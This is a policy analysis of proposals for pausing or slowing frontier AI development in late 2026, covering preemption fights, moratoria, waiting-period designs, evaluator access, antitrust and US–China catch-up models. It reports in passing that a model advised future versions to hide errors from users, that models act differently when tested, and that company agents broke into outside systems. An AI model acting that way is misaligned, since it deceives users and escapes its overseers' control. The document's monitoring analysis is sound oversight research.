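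Congress might still override the state laws after they take effect. The attempts so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a revised outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand.

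The FRONTIER Act would override state rules for three years. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a broad override less likely from January.

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 867, a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). The banned activity is easy to define, and an inspector can find violations in a shop. It's too early to say whether anyone will use the four years to write safety rules for these toys. The ban does not affect the development of the models inside them.

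### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers presented during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. The organisers gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice of red lines to governments.

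No such agreement existed in early December 2026, and negotiators could hardly produce one with verification and enforcement in the few weeks left. The call had allowed 15 months. The nuclear test ban took nearly four years from the American law that set a date for it, even though its negotiators already knew what they wanted to ban and had argued for decades about how to detect it.

Judging the call only by its date would be harsh, because its signatories had no power over governments and probably chose a near date to convey urgency. A campaign can also succeed by getting a subject onto the agenda. But the call lacked almost everything that makes a deadline work. No particular government had to call a conference or write a draft, and none would face consequences for doing nothing. An institution that can already make law has a much easier job. The EU's two new bans became binding within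 the same 15 months, though they cover only the EU and two practices that almost nobody defends.

### Moratoria on data centres

A government can refuse to connect a data centre to the electricity grid even if it cannot easily define a dangerous training run. Data centres have also become politically important. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterm elections.

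Texas, one of the largest markets for data centres, paused grid approvals in August 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a nationwide moratorium on building new AI data centres until national safeguards were in place. Congress has not passed their bill. The moratorium would end only once Congress had written those safeguards into law, so it could last for years if legislators disagreed.

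Most support for such measures comes from worries about electricity prices, water and noise rather than the pace of AI. A local pause can address those worries even if it has no effect on AI development. Its ability to slow AI is seriously limited because a developer can train a model far from its customers, and so can build wherever it gets power first.

Suppose a company plans to open four data centres of equal size on the same day two years from now, and one of them is in a state that pauses approvals for six months. If the company moves that project to another state and opens it three months late, it has about 6% less new computing power over the first year than it planned. If a national moratorium delayed all four by six months, the company would have 50% less. Even then, it could build abroad or protect its training runs by giving customers less computing power.

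A pause on approvals in 2026 would also have a delayed effect. It would mainly limit the computing power available from 2028 onward, because data centres that are already running or have their connections would be unaffected. That could help someone who wants slower growth over several years, but it is nearly useless for gaining six weeks before a particular model. It could also leave an overhang of unused chips.

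### Why some dates held and others did not

| Date | Who had to act first | If nobody acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency tasks, 2024 | The agencies | No penalty | Most confirmed, key rules never finished |
| US agency tasks, March 2026 | The agencies | No penalty | All three missed |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, 2025 | Developers | Duties began anyway | Kept |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Standards bodies and national governments | Duties would have begun without standards | Postponed |
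| California's frontier law, January 2026 | Developers | Duties began anyway | Kept |
| Colorado's first AI law, 2026 | Many companies in many industries | Duties would have begun | Postponed, then replaced |
| Red lines, end of 2026 | All major governments | No consequence | No agreement by early December |

Deadlines are more likely to be missed when several parties have to finish their work in turn. If a standards body, a national authority and a company each have an 80% chance of being on time, there is about a 51% chance that all three will be. The deadlines for publishing safety frameworks didn't have this problem because each developer could write its own.

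A date can be postponed even when severe consequences would follow by default. The European high-risk duties and Colorado's first law would both have taken effect automatically, so companies pressed hard for a delay and legislators finally granted it. An automatic default works best when the people it would hurt can comply on their own. Agencies, by contrast, had little pressure to meet their deadlines, because officials faced no penalty for missing them and the companies concerned were often happy to wait.

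The requirements that took effect on time were also the least demanding. Leading developers already had safety frameworks when California required them to publish one, so the law probably changed their behaviour less than its on-time start suggests. The EU's enforcement powers and New York's reports on internal use may change developers' behaviour more, but both are too new to judge.

When an agency misses a legal deadline for setting safety standards, companies carry on without them. If the law instead bans an activity until the standards exist, the delay prolongs the ban. Companies then want rules quickly, as the scientists at Asilomar did, but Colorado and the EU show that companies may find it easier to persuade legislators to change the law.

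## What would a short legal pause require, and could one country enforce it?

No government has ordered an AI company to pause its research, so every design for a legal pause is still only a proposal. The designs differ mainly in what an inspector would have to check. Counting the chips that serve customers is fairly easy, but judging the purpose of an experiment is much harder. One country could probably enforce the simplest designs on its own companies if it passed a law giving inspectors access.

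### Amodei's waiting period and thresholds

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. The law would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to develop later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the exemptions would be narrow, and that Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

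The essay leaves most of the procedure to legislators. A working version might have five steps:

1. The company tells the agency that it has finished training a model and records a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters them.
2. The agency tests whether the model is much more capable than earlier ones.
3. If it is, the company shuts the model out of its research systems, except for approved safety projects.
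4. Inspectors check who used the model and for what.
5. At the end of the period, the agency lets the wait lapse or extends it.

Legislators would have to define "much more capable". Suppose the agency sets the limit at ten points on a capability index, and a company improves its models four points at a time. No model has to wait if the agency compares each one only with the one before, but every third model has to wait if the agency compares each one with the last model that completed the wait. Legislators would also have to define the end of training, because companies save working copies of a model along the way and could start using one early.

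The law also has to specify what happens if the agency hasn't finished its tests when the wait is due to end. If the wait ends anyway, the company gains from a slow agency. If it continues, the company has a reason to lobby for weaker rules, as companies did over the EU's requirements for high-risk AI.

A waiting period only delays the use of each model, but Amodei's other restriction could stop one for good. WPXI reports that he would bar companies from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. According to Diario TI, an agency would set the thresholds, and the essay doesn't propose specific ones. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a danger was unacceptable, the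 regulator could stop a release, a training run or internal use. The moratorium would have no fixed length because it would end only when the safeguards had caught up.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project would start with a blunter rule that companies use their computing power only to serve outside customers. Any chips not needed for this would have to sit idle. Inspection would be fairly simple, because any training would break the rule.

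The group's next option lets some research continue. Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with a million chips would use 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for safety, leaving 50,000 for improving capabilities. If it quietly moved 20,000 chips from customers to capabilities, the customers' share would fall only from 70% to 68%, but computing power for capabilities would rise by 40%, so inspectors would need precise measurements. They could check the company's records of chip use against its customers' bills and its electricity use.

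The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive internal access, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within one country. If the penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power. The group also wants funding for software that can prove what a chip has run without revealing the company's secrets. It considers this software useful but not essential within one country, whereas a treaty between governments would need stronger checks in the hardware.

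Another option is to allow only models at least nine months old to assist AI research. A fingerprint recorded when training ended would establish a model's age, but lawmakers would have to decide whether further training makes an old model count as new. Auditors would also have to examine what newer models were doing and decide whether it was AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. It would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit.

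The group thinks the ideal option, if a government could run it well, would be to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That limit is very permissive, because if three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. The estimates would also depend on judgement, so companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule on computing power is harder to abuse in either way because it applies the same percentages to everyone.

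### OpenAI's rising limit

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, but it contains no waiting period. Altman and Brockman want the limits to change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He had asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

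OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces, so a lower score is better.

Perplexity scores depend on how a model divides up the text. Suppose two models give a passage a probability of 1 in 2^80, but one splits it into 20 pieces and the other into 40. Their perplexities are 2^(80/20) = 16 and 2^(80/40) = 4, although they predict the passage equally well. A regulator could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character and giving every model the same unpublished texts.

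Correcting for what perplexity leaves out would be harder. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

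OpenAI's first threshold would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. An inspector could plant 1,000 examples of forbidden behaviour and count how many the monitoring system caught. Even if it caught 990, the inspector would learn little about how well it catches behaviour that nobody had thought to plant. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes two findings that make such tests harder to trust. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

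OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Its earlier plan for federal rules was also weak on enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan's evaluator could not block a deployment. Under Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, the government could block or reverse one. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's plan needed to work did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

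### Coordinated pausing, an idea from 2023

The idea of stopping at a danger threshold is older than either company's proposal. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out a scheme in which developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. They would all resume only after the developers had analysed the problem, added safeguards and met certain safety thresholds.

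Alaga and Schuett's scheme would go further than most current proposals, because developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale. But it does not specify what counts as failing a test or which models are similar, and companies would argue about both. When agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the two companies paused separately and for different periods.

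| Design | What an inspector would measure | Where disputes are likely |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Capability of the new model, who used it and for what | What counts as safety work |
| Capability thresholds | Capability and quality of safeguards | Whether the safeguards match the danger |
| All computing power for customers | Whether any training took place | Work that prepares for later training |
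| Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | Computing power spent on each purpose | Small errors, and what may stay unpublished |
| Nine-month rule | Age of each model, and what newer ones do | Updated models, and what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Assessors' estimates of danger | The estimates themselves |
| OpenAI's rising limit | Perplexity, other test scores and monitoring | Comparing companies' scores |
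| Coordinated pausing | Dangerous capabilities | Which models are similar enough to stop |

### Why safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research

The more of its work a company can label as safety, the less the waiting period restricts the company. The label is often debatable because many projects improve both safety and capabilities.

Suppose researchers find a way to stop a model from cheating on programming tests. The model becomes more trustworthy, but also a better programmer, because training now rewards only real solutions. An inspector who read the code could not tell which result the researchers wanted, and might not know that the method had improved the company's next model.

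The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the question by requiring companies to publish their safety research. But a company may then keep its best code out of its safety experiments, making them less relevant to the systems it runs. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities.

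The group also considers letting a company keep the research private. Auditors would check that the work was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using the results in its frontier models. If the gain was large, the regulator could change the required share. This would protect secrets, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

Lawmakers could apply the publication rule to a waiting period by giving safety teams early access to a new model only if they published their work. Inspectors would then mainly need to check whether the teams had published their results. Some security research would still need to stay private, because publishing a weakness before fixing it would help attackers.

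### What evaluators, audits, whistleblowers and penalties can each establish

Embedded evaluators can learn how a company works from day to day. They can read plans, question engineers and notice when a project continues under a new name. They are useful for checking whether a company is complying with a waiting period, because the evidence is scattered across many teams.

An audit is better for checking a particular figure, such as the share of computing power that went to customers in March, and provides little information about anything outside its scope.

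A whistleblower can reveal intent, for example by reporting that managers told staff to describe capabilities work as safety work. But a lack of reports doesn't prove that a company is complying, because staff may be afraid to speak or may not know about a violation. Alaga and Schuett suggest letting employees report to a trusted party such as a regulator, and letting outsiders read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

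Penalties affect whether a company obeys a pause. Suppose breaking a 60-day pause is worth $500 million to a company, and inspectors have a one in four chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, which would be too low. If better inspection raised the chance of detection to one in two, a penalty just above $1 billion would be enough.

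Companies can also comply on paper without changing what they do. Mowshowitz worries that they could game risk reports, and notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for California's law in addition to its own policy. He sees this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the regulator and another to follow itself. An embedded evaluator could check which one the staff follow.

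### How evaluator access has worked so far

Outside access to AI companies has grown quickly. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For its investigation in 2026, METR also saw figures on training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents and test scores for unreleased models, according to Mowshowitz. An inspector checking compliance with a pause would need many of the same records, so the investigation is good evidence that outsiders can examine them.

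The terms were less encouraging, because Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and could redact anything from the public version of METR's report, which was about 100 pages long. METR could say only that information was missing and whether its findings depended on it. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

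Redaction would be less of a problem for a legal pause because a regulator could read the full report in confidence. Only the public would have to rely on the regulator's judgement.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators work separately from that investigation and under different terms. There was a question about the independence of the company's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

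In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz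 welcomes the choice of organisations but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
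| Publication | Anthropic cannot block reports | Apollo publishes its conclusions, but can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

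An evaluator who may examine only certain claims about certain models cannot confirm that a company has paused all training. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to what verifying a pause would require, but the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compared them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. Six people could probably verify a narrow rule, such as a ban on using one new model for research, but they could not review everything the company does.

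### Who could order a pause

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down. It adds that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that an agency with the power to compel audits may require a new law. It mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, as one way to influence the supply of computing power.

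A pause based on a broad reading of an old law would probably end up in court. A company could ask a judge to suspend the order, as xAI did with Colorado's AI law. Even a temporary suspension could defeat a short pause. If a judge suspended a 60-day order for all 60 days, the company would avoid the pause even if the court later upheld the order. A new statute that clearly authorised the pause would reduce this risk.

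The AI Futures Project thinks state governments might be able to enforce some of its proposals. California is already testing its existing powers in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But a waiting period has to bind every company in advance, which a lawsuit against one company over past harm can't do.

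### Antitrust risk when rivals agree to slow down

A voluntary agreement would not require a new law, but it could violate US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to stop training for 60 days, a court might see it as an agreement to limit supply.

A safety motive would not necessarily protect AI companies that agreed among themselves to pause from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court did not accept this as a justification. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because competitors can also work together to hold back improvements that would protect the public. The Justice Department accused carmakers of doing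 this with pollution controls in 1969.

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust as an obstacle to coordinated pausing. They describe four versions of the scheme, and the legal risk probably differs between them:

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there may be no agreement to challenge.
- If developers agree among themselves when to pause, the risk is greatest.
- If they all use the same auditor, who tells the others when a model fails, the risk may be lower. But a court could still find that they had made an agreement through the auditor.
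- If the law requires them to test their models and pause, they are obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

OpenAI's call for shared standards could raise antitrust problems if the companies wrote and enforced the standards themselves. Amodei's legislation would largely avoid those problems. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but the exemption would have to be narrow enough that companies could not use it to fix prices or delay products for profit.

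### Prospects in Congress

Democratic control of both houses of Congress from January 2027 does not make a mandatory pause likely. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each house. UA.News describes Trump as sceptical of calls to slow down, and his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

Supporters of stronger rules also disagree about which rules they want. Amodei's essay is an outline without bill text. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar says slowing down is not enough. A member of Congress who wants a permanent ban may see a 60-day wait as a useful start or as an excuse to do nothing more.

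A law requiring embedded evaluators is more likely to pass than one requiring a waiting period. Six leading companies have already accepted independent assessment in their White House accord, so the law would mainly make that promise binding and set minimum terms for access. It would not slow development by itself, but it would put evaluators in place before they were needed to enforce a pause. A major incident could quickly build political support for a pause, and a government that already had evaluators could then act within weeks.

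### Do leading companies write rules to suit themselves?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai was milder, finding that Amodei's June 2026 proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests, market position and political needs.

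Critics gained new evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. Diario TI reports that the draft sought to override state laws, whereas Amodei's November essay would let states go further than federal law in most areas. According to UA.News, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the provision on state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever its essays propose.

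Sacks complains that Anthropic wants burdensome rules that keep competitors out, while Bullock complains of almost the opposite, that it wants light rules for itself. A weak federal law that blocked stronger state laws would fit Bullock's complaint much better than Sacks's.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason. According to UA.News, he thinks capture usually happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is public and most people distrust the industry. The public learned of the draft only through a leak, which weakens this argument a little. But Anthropic promised changes soon afterwards, which suggests that public attention has some effect.

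Amodei's outline also contains features that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to choose. It exempts smaller developers, who would suffer most from expensive paperwork, and it would let a regulator block Anthropic's own models. Companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

The waiting period could still favour the leader, depending on how legislators define "much more capable". If it means more capable than any model already in use, the wait falls mainly on the leading company, and others can catch up. If it means more capable than the same company's previous model, a follower also has to wait, even to reach a level the leader passed months ago. A leader with a three-month advantage would then be much more likely to keep it. The second definition would make the law safer if followers are careless, but it would also be worth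 a great deal of money to whichever company was ahead when the law took effect.

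## Would a pause in one country let another overtake it?

Opponents of a national pause say that it restricts only those who are careful. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2023 debate in which critics argued that if the United States stopped training frontier models for six months and China did not, Americans would end up where they had started, except that China would have caught up. Nobody would be safer either, because Chinese developers would finish a dangerous system no later than without the pause, and it could harm Americans too. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

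How much a pause would weaken the United States' position relative to China depends on the size of the American lead and on whether China could keep up its speed once it had nobody to follow.

### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are as capable as the best American models were about four to eight months ago. If time horizons double every four months, a six-month American lead means the leading Chinese model can handle tasks about a third as long as the leading American one can.

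In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's open model trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by about six months. This only loosely supports the AI Futures Project's figure, because he is judging his own institute's product and the institute isn't Chinese.

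Comparisons of released models can also understate the lead. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, and during that time a Chinese company that released its models immediately would have looked up to four months closer to Anthropic than it was.

The gap between the United States and China is far larger in chips than in models. The Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that computing power was the only area in which China lagged meaningfully. If China is only months behind in models with about 2% of US chip production, much of its progress probably comes from sources other than computing power. But production figures leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, or that they rent through data centres abroad.

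### Why a follower slows when the leader stops

A follower can read the leader's published research and train its own models on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation. Brookings reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was responsible. A follower may also steal model weights or unpublished methods.

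Learning from the leader gets harder when the leader pauses. The follower can keep copying the leader's existing models for a while, but it has less left to learn from them each month and eventually has to make its own discoveries. The AI Futures Project therefore expects a US pause to slow China as well.

Theft can wipe out a lead at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it almost immediately. If companies slowed their research while hurrying to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

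### Would China need a year to catch up?

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, a judgement for which it gives no calculation. Gan (2026) worked out in *Agreements Have a Clock* what would have to be true for the estimate to hold.

In Gan's model, the follower makes a fixed amount of progress each month through its own research, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. When the leader halts, the follower's own research continues, but copying contributes less and less as the gap shrinks. If δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt, then:

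Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Under the second formula, China would take 12 months to close a four-month American lead if copying American progress supplied 94% of its own. For a six-month lead the figure is 80%, and for an eight-month lead it is 58%.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Brookings considers distillation serious but says it does not fully explain how Chinese companies built world-class models. Gan also counts theft and the use of published methods as copying, so 80% is possible, but high. If copying supplied only half of China's progress, a six-month lead would last 8.3 months after a halt. If it supplied a third, the lead would last 7.3 months. A range of eight to twelve months therefore seems easier to defend than a full year. Gan takes the one-year figure from the AI Futures Project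 as an input, so his work does not independently confirm it.

The follower's computing power matters just as much. In a fuller version of the model, where AI speeds up research and computing power keeps growing, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### What three pauses would cost

Suppose the United States leads China by six months and makes no progress during a pause. The table compares two scenarios, one in which China keeps its present speed and one in which 80% of its progress comes from copying when the pause begins. The remaining lead is measured in months of progress at the pre-pause American pace.

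| American pause | Lead left if China keeps its speed | Lead left if China depends on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.5 months | 4.6 months |
| Three months | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| One year | None; China is six months ahead | None; the two are level |

Whether China depends on copying American companies makes almost no difference during a six-week pause, because at first there is still plenty to copy. It matters more afterward. If China's speed doesn't depend on American progress, a lead that has shrunk to three months stays at three months. If China does depend on copying, the lead grows back once American companies return to their old pace, because a follower that is closer behind has less to copy. In this example, the United States would regain about half the lost lead within roughly five months.

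A real six-week pause would probably reduce the United States' lead by less than the table suggests. If the net delay were 2.1 weeks, as in the earlier example, the lead would shrink by about half a month.

The objection is therefore weak against a pause of a few weeks and strong against a pause of a year. A three-month pause is harder to judge. If the lead is really four months and China does not depend on copying, the pause would leave a lead of only one month.

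Slowing down is much safer than stopping. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in his example runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the leader could maintain that pace by using only 0.86% of its computing power on capabilities. The AI Futures Project's proposal would leave companies 5%, well above that minimum. At 0.5%, China would overtake the leader after about 20 months.

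### Whether the leader gains any safety

Gan also simulated the risk of catastrophe, starting from the AI Futures Project's guess of 75% for an unrestrained American programme. In the simulation, the combined risk is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the United States alone pauses for 12 months, almost as low as the 27% if both countries do.

But the result depends on Gan's assumption, which many people would reject, that the danger from both programmes ends as soon as one country has AI that outperforms top experts at everything, for example because that country can then protect itself from the other's AI. If the danger continues until the second country has finished too, even a 24-month pause by both leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under Gan's assumption. Whether a unilateral pause makes anyone safer may depend more on when the danger ends than on the length of the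 lead.

The case for saving a slowdown for the most dangerous stage also looks weaker when there is a rival. In Gan's simulation with China racing, a monthly limit on risk and a rule that only older models may do AI research both raised global risk, even though they lowered the risk from American companies. They slow the United States late, when China can catch up with very capable systems. Rules that reserve computing power for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly and give China less chance to catch up at the end.

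### Chip controls as a complement

During a long American pause, China would have to rely more and more on its own research, which needs chips. Export controls could therefore delay China's catching up. In the example with a six-month lead, halving the speed of China's own research would mean it took a little over 16 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the speed of its copying would have almost the same effect, so better security and fewer distillation campaigns matter about as much as tighter chip controls. Brookings reports that American companies already share information to stop distillation.

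Amodei made coordination with China the third step of his September plan, and his November essay pairs it with "holding the line on export controls". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has taken the opposite side in the argument over China all year. Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, after closed briefings with two House committees.

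Another Brookings article argues that loosening the controls may be right if superintelligence is not close, because there is much less to protect if progress levels off. If superintelligence is close, the first country to reach it will be hard to imitate, and the United States should restrict chips as tightly as it can enforce. The same forecast affects whether a pause is worthwhile, so people who want a pause because they expect superintelligence soon usually have reason to want tight controls too.

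Asking China to slow down while denying it chips has a diplomatic drawback, because it looks very much like an attempt to keep China behind.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

China appears to have read it that way. Within days of Amodei's September essay, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, Homeland Security Newswire notes. But in June he said that he had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. After Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported at the time that the next exchange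 was due by November.

An incident channel could keep either country from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack, but it does not limit what either one builds. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither government has so far agreed to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

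The "Pacing the Frontier" letter from employees of AI companies went further and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. They did not agree on what the tools should be, and one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would still rather have a plan than panic.

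The American public may be less worried about China than the US government is. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that most Americans would support US companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. However, Krueger campaigns for a moratorium. People who favour a pause in a poll may also change their minds if China catches up.

### Pauses that continue only if the other side reciprocates

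A conditional pause is meant to avoid the choice between racing and stopping alone. One country pauses first, or offers to, and stays paused only while the other does the same. The AI Futures Project suggests this approach for its proposed limit on risk. The United States would begin with a limit it could keep to alone, tighten it if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China sped up. Anthropic's June offer was stricter because it would require companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under rules that everyone could check.

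Short terms make a conditional pause much less risky. Suppose the United States stops for 90 days and says it will extend the pause only if China can show that it has stopped too. If China cheats and nobody notices, the American lead falls from six months to about three and a half. American companies then start again, so the end date limits the loss even without inspectors.

Gan's general rule is that the leader keeps its lead if it restarts before the follower can catch up, either because it has detected a breach and responded or because the pause has expired. A country that is bad at detecting breaches should therefore agree only to short pauses. Renewing a pause without good evidence of compliance is risky. If China cheated throughout four consecutive 90-day pauses, it would have almost enough time to catch up.

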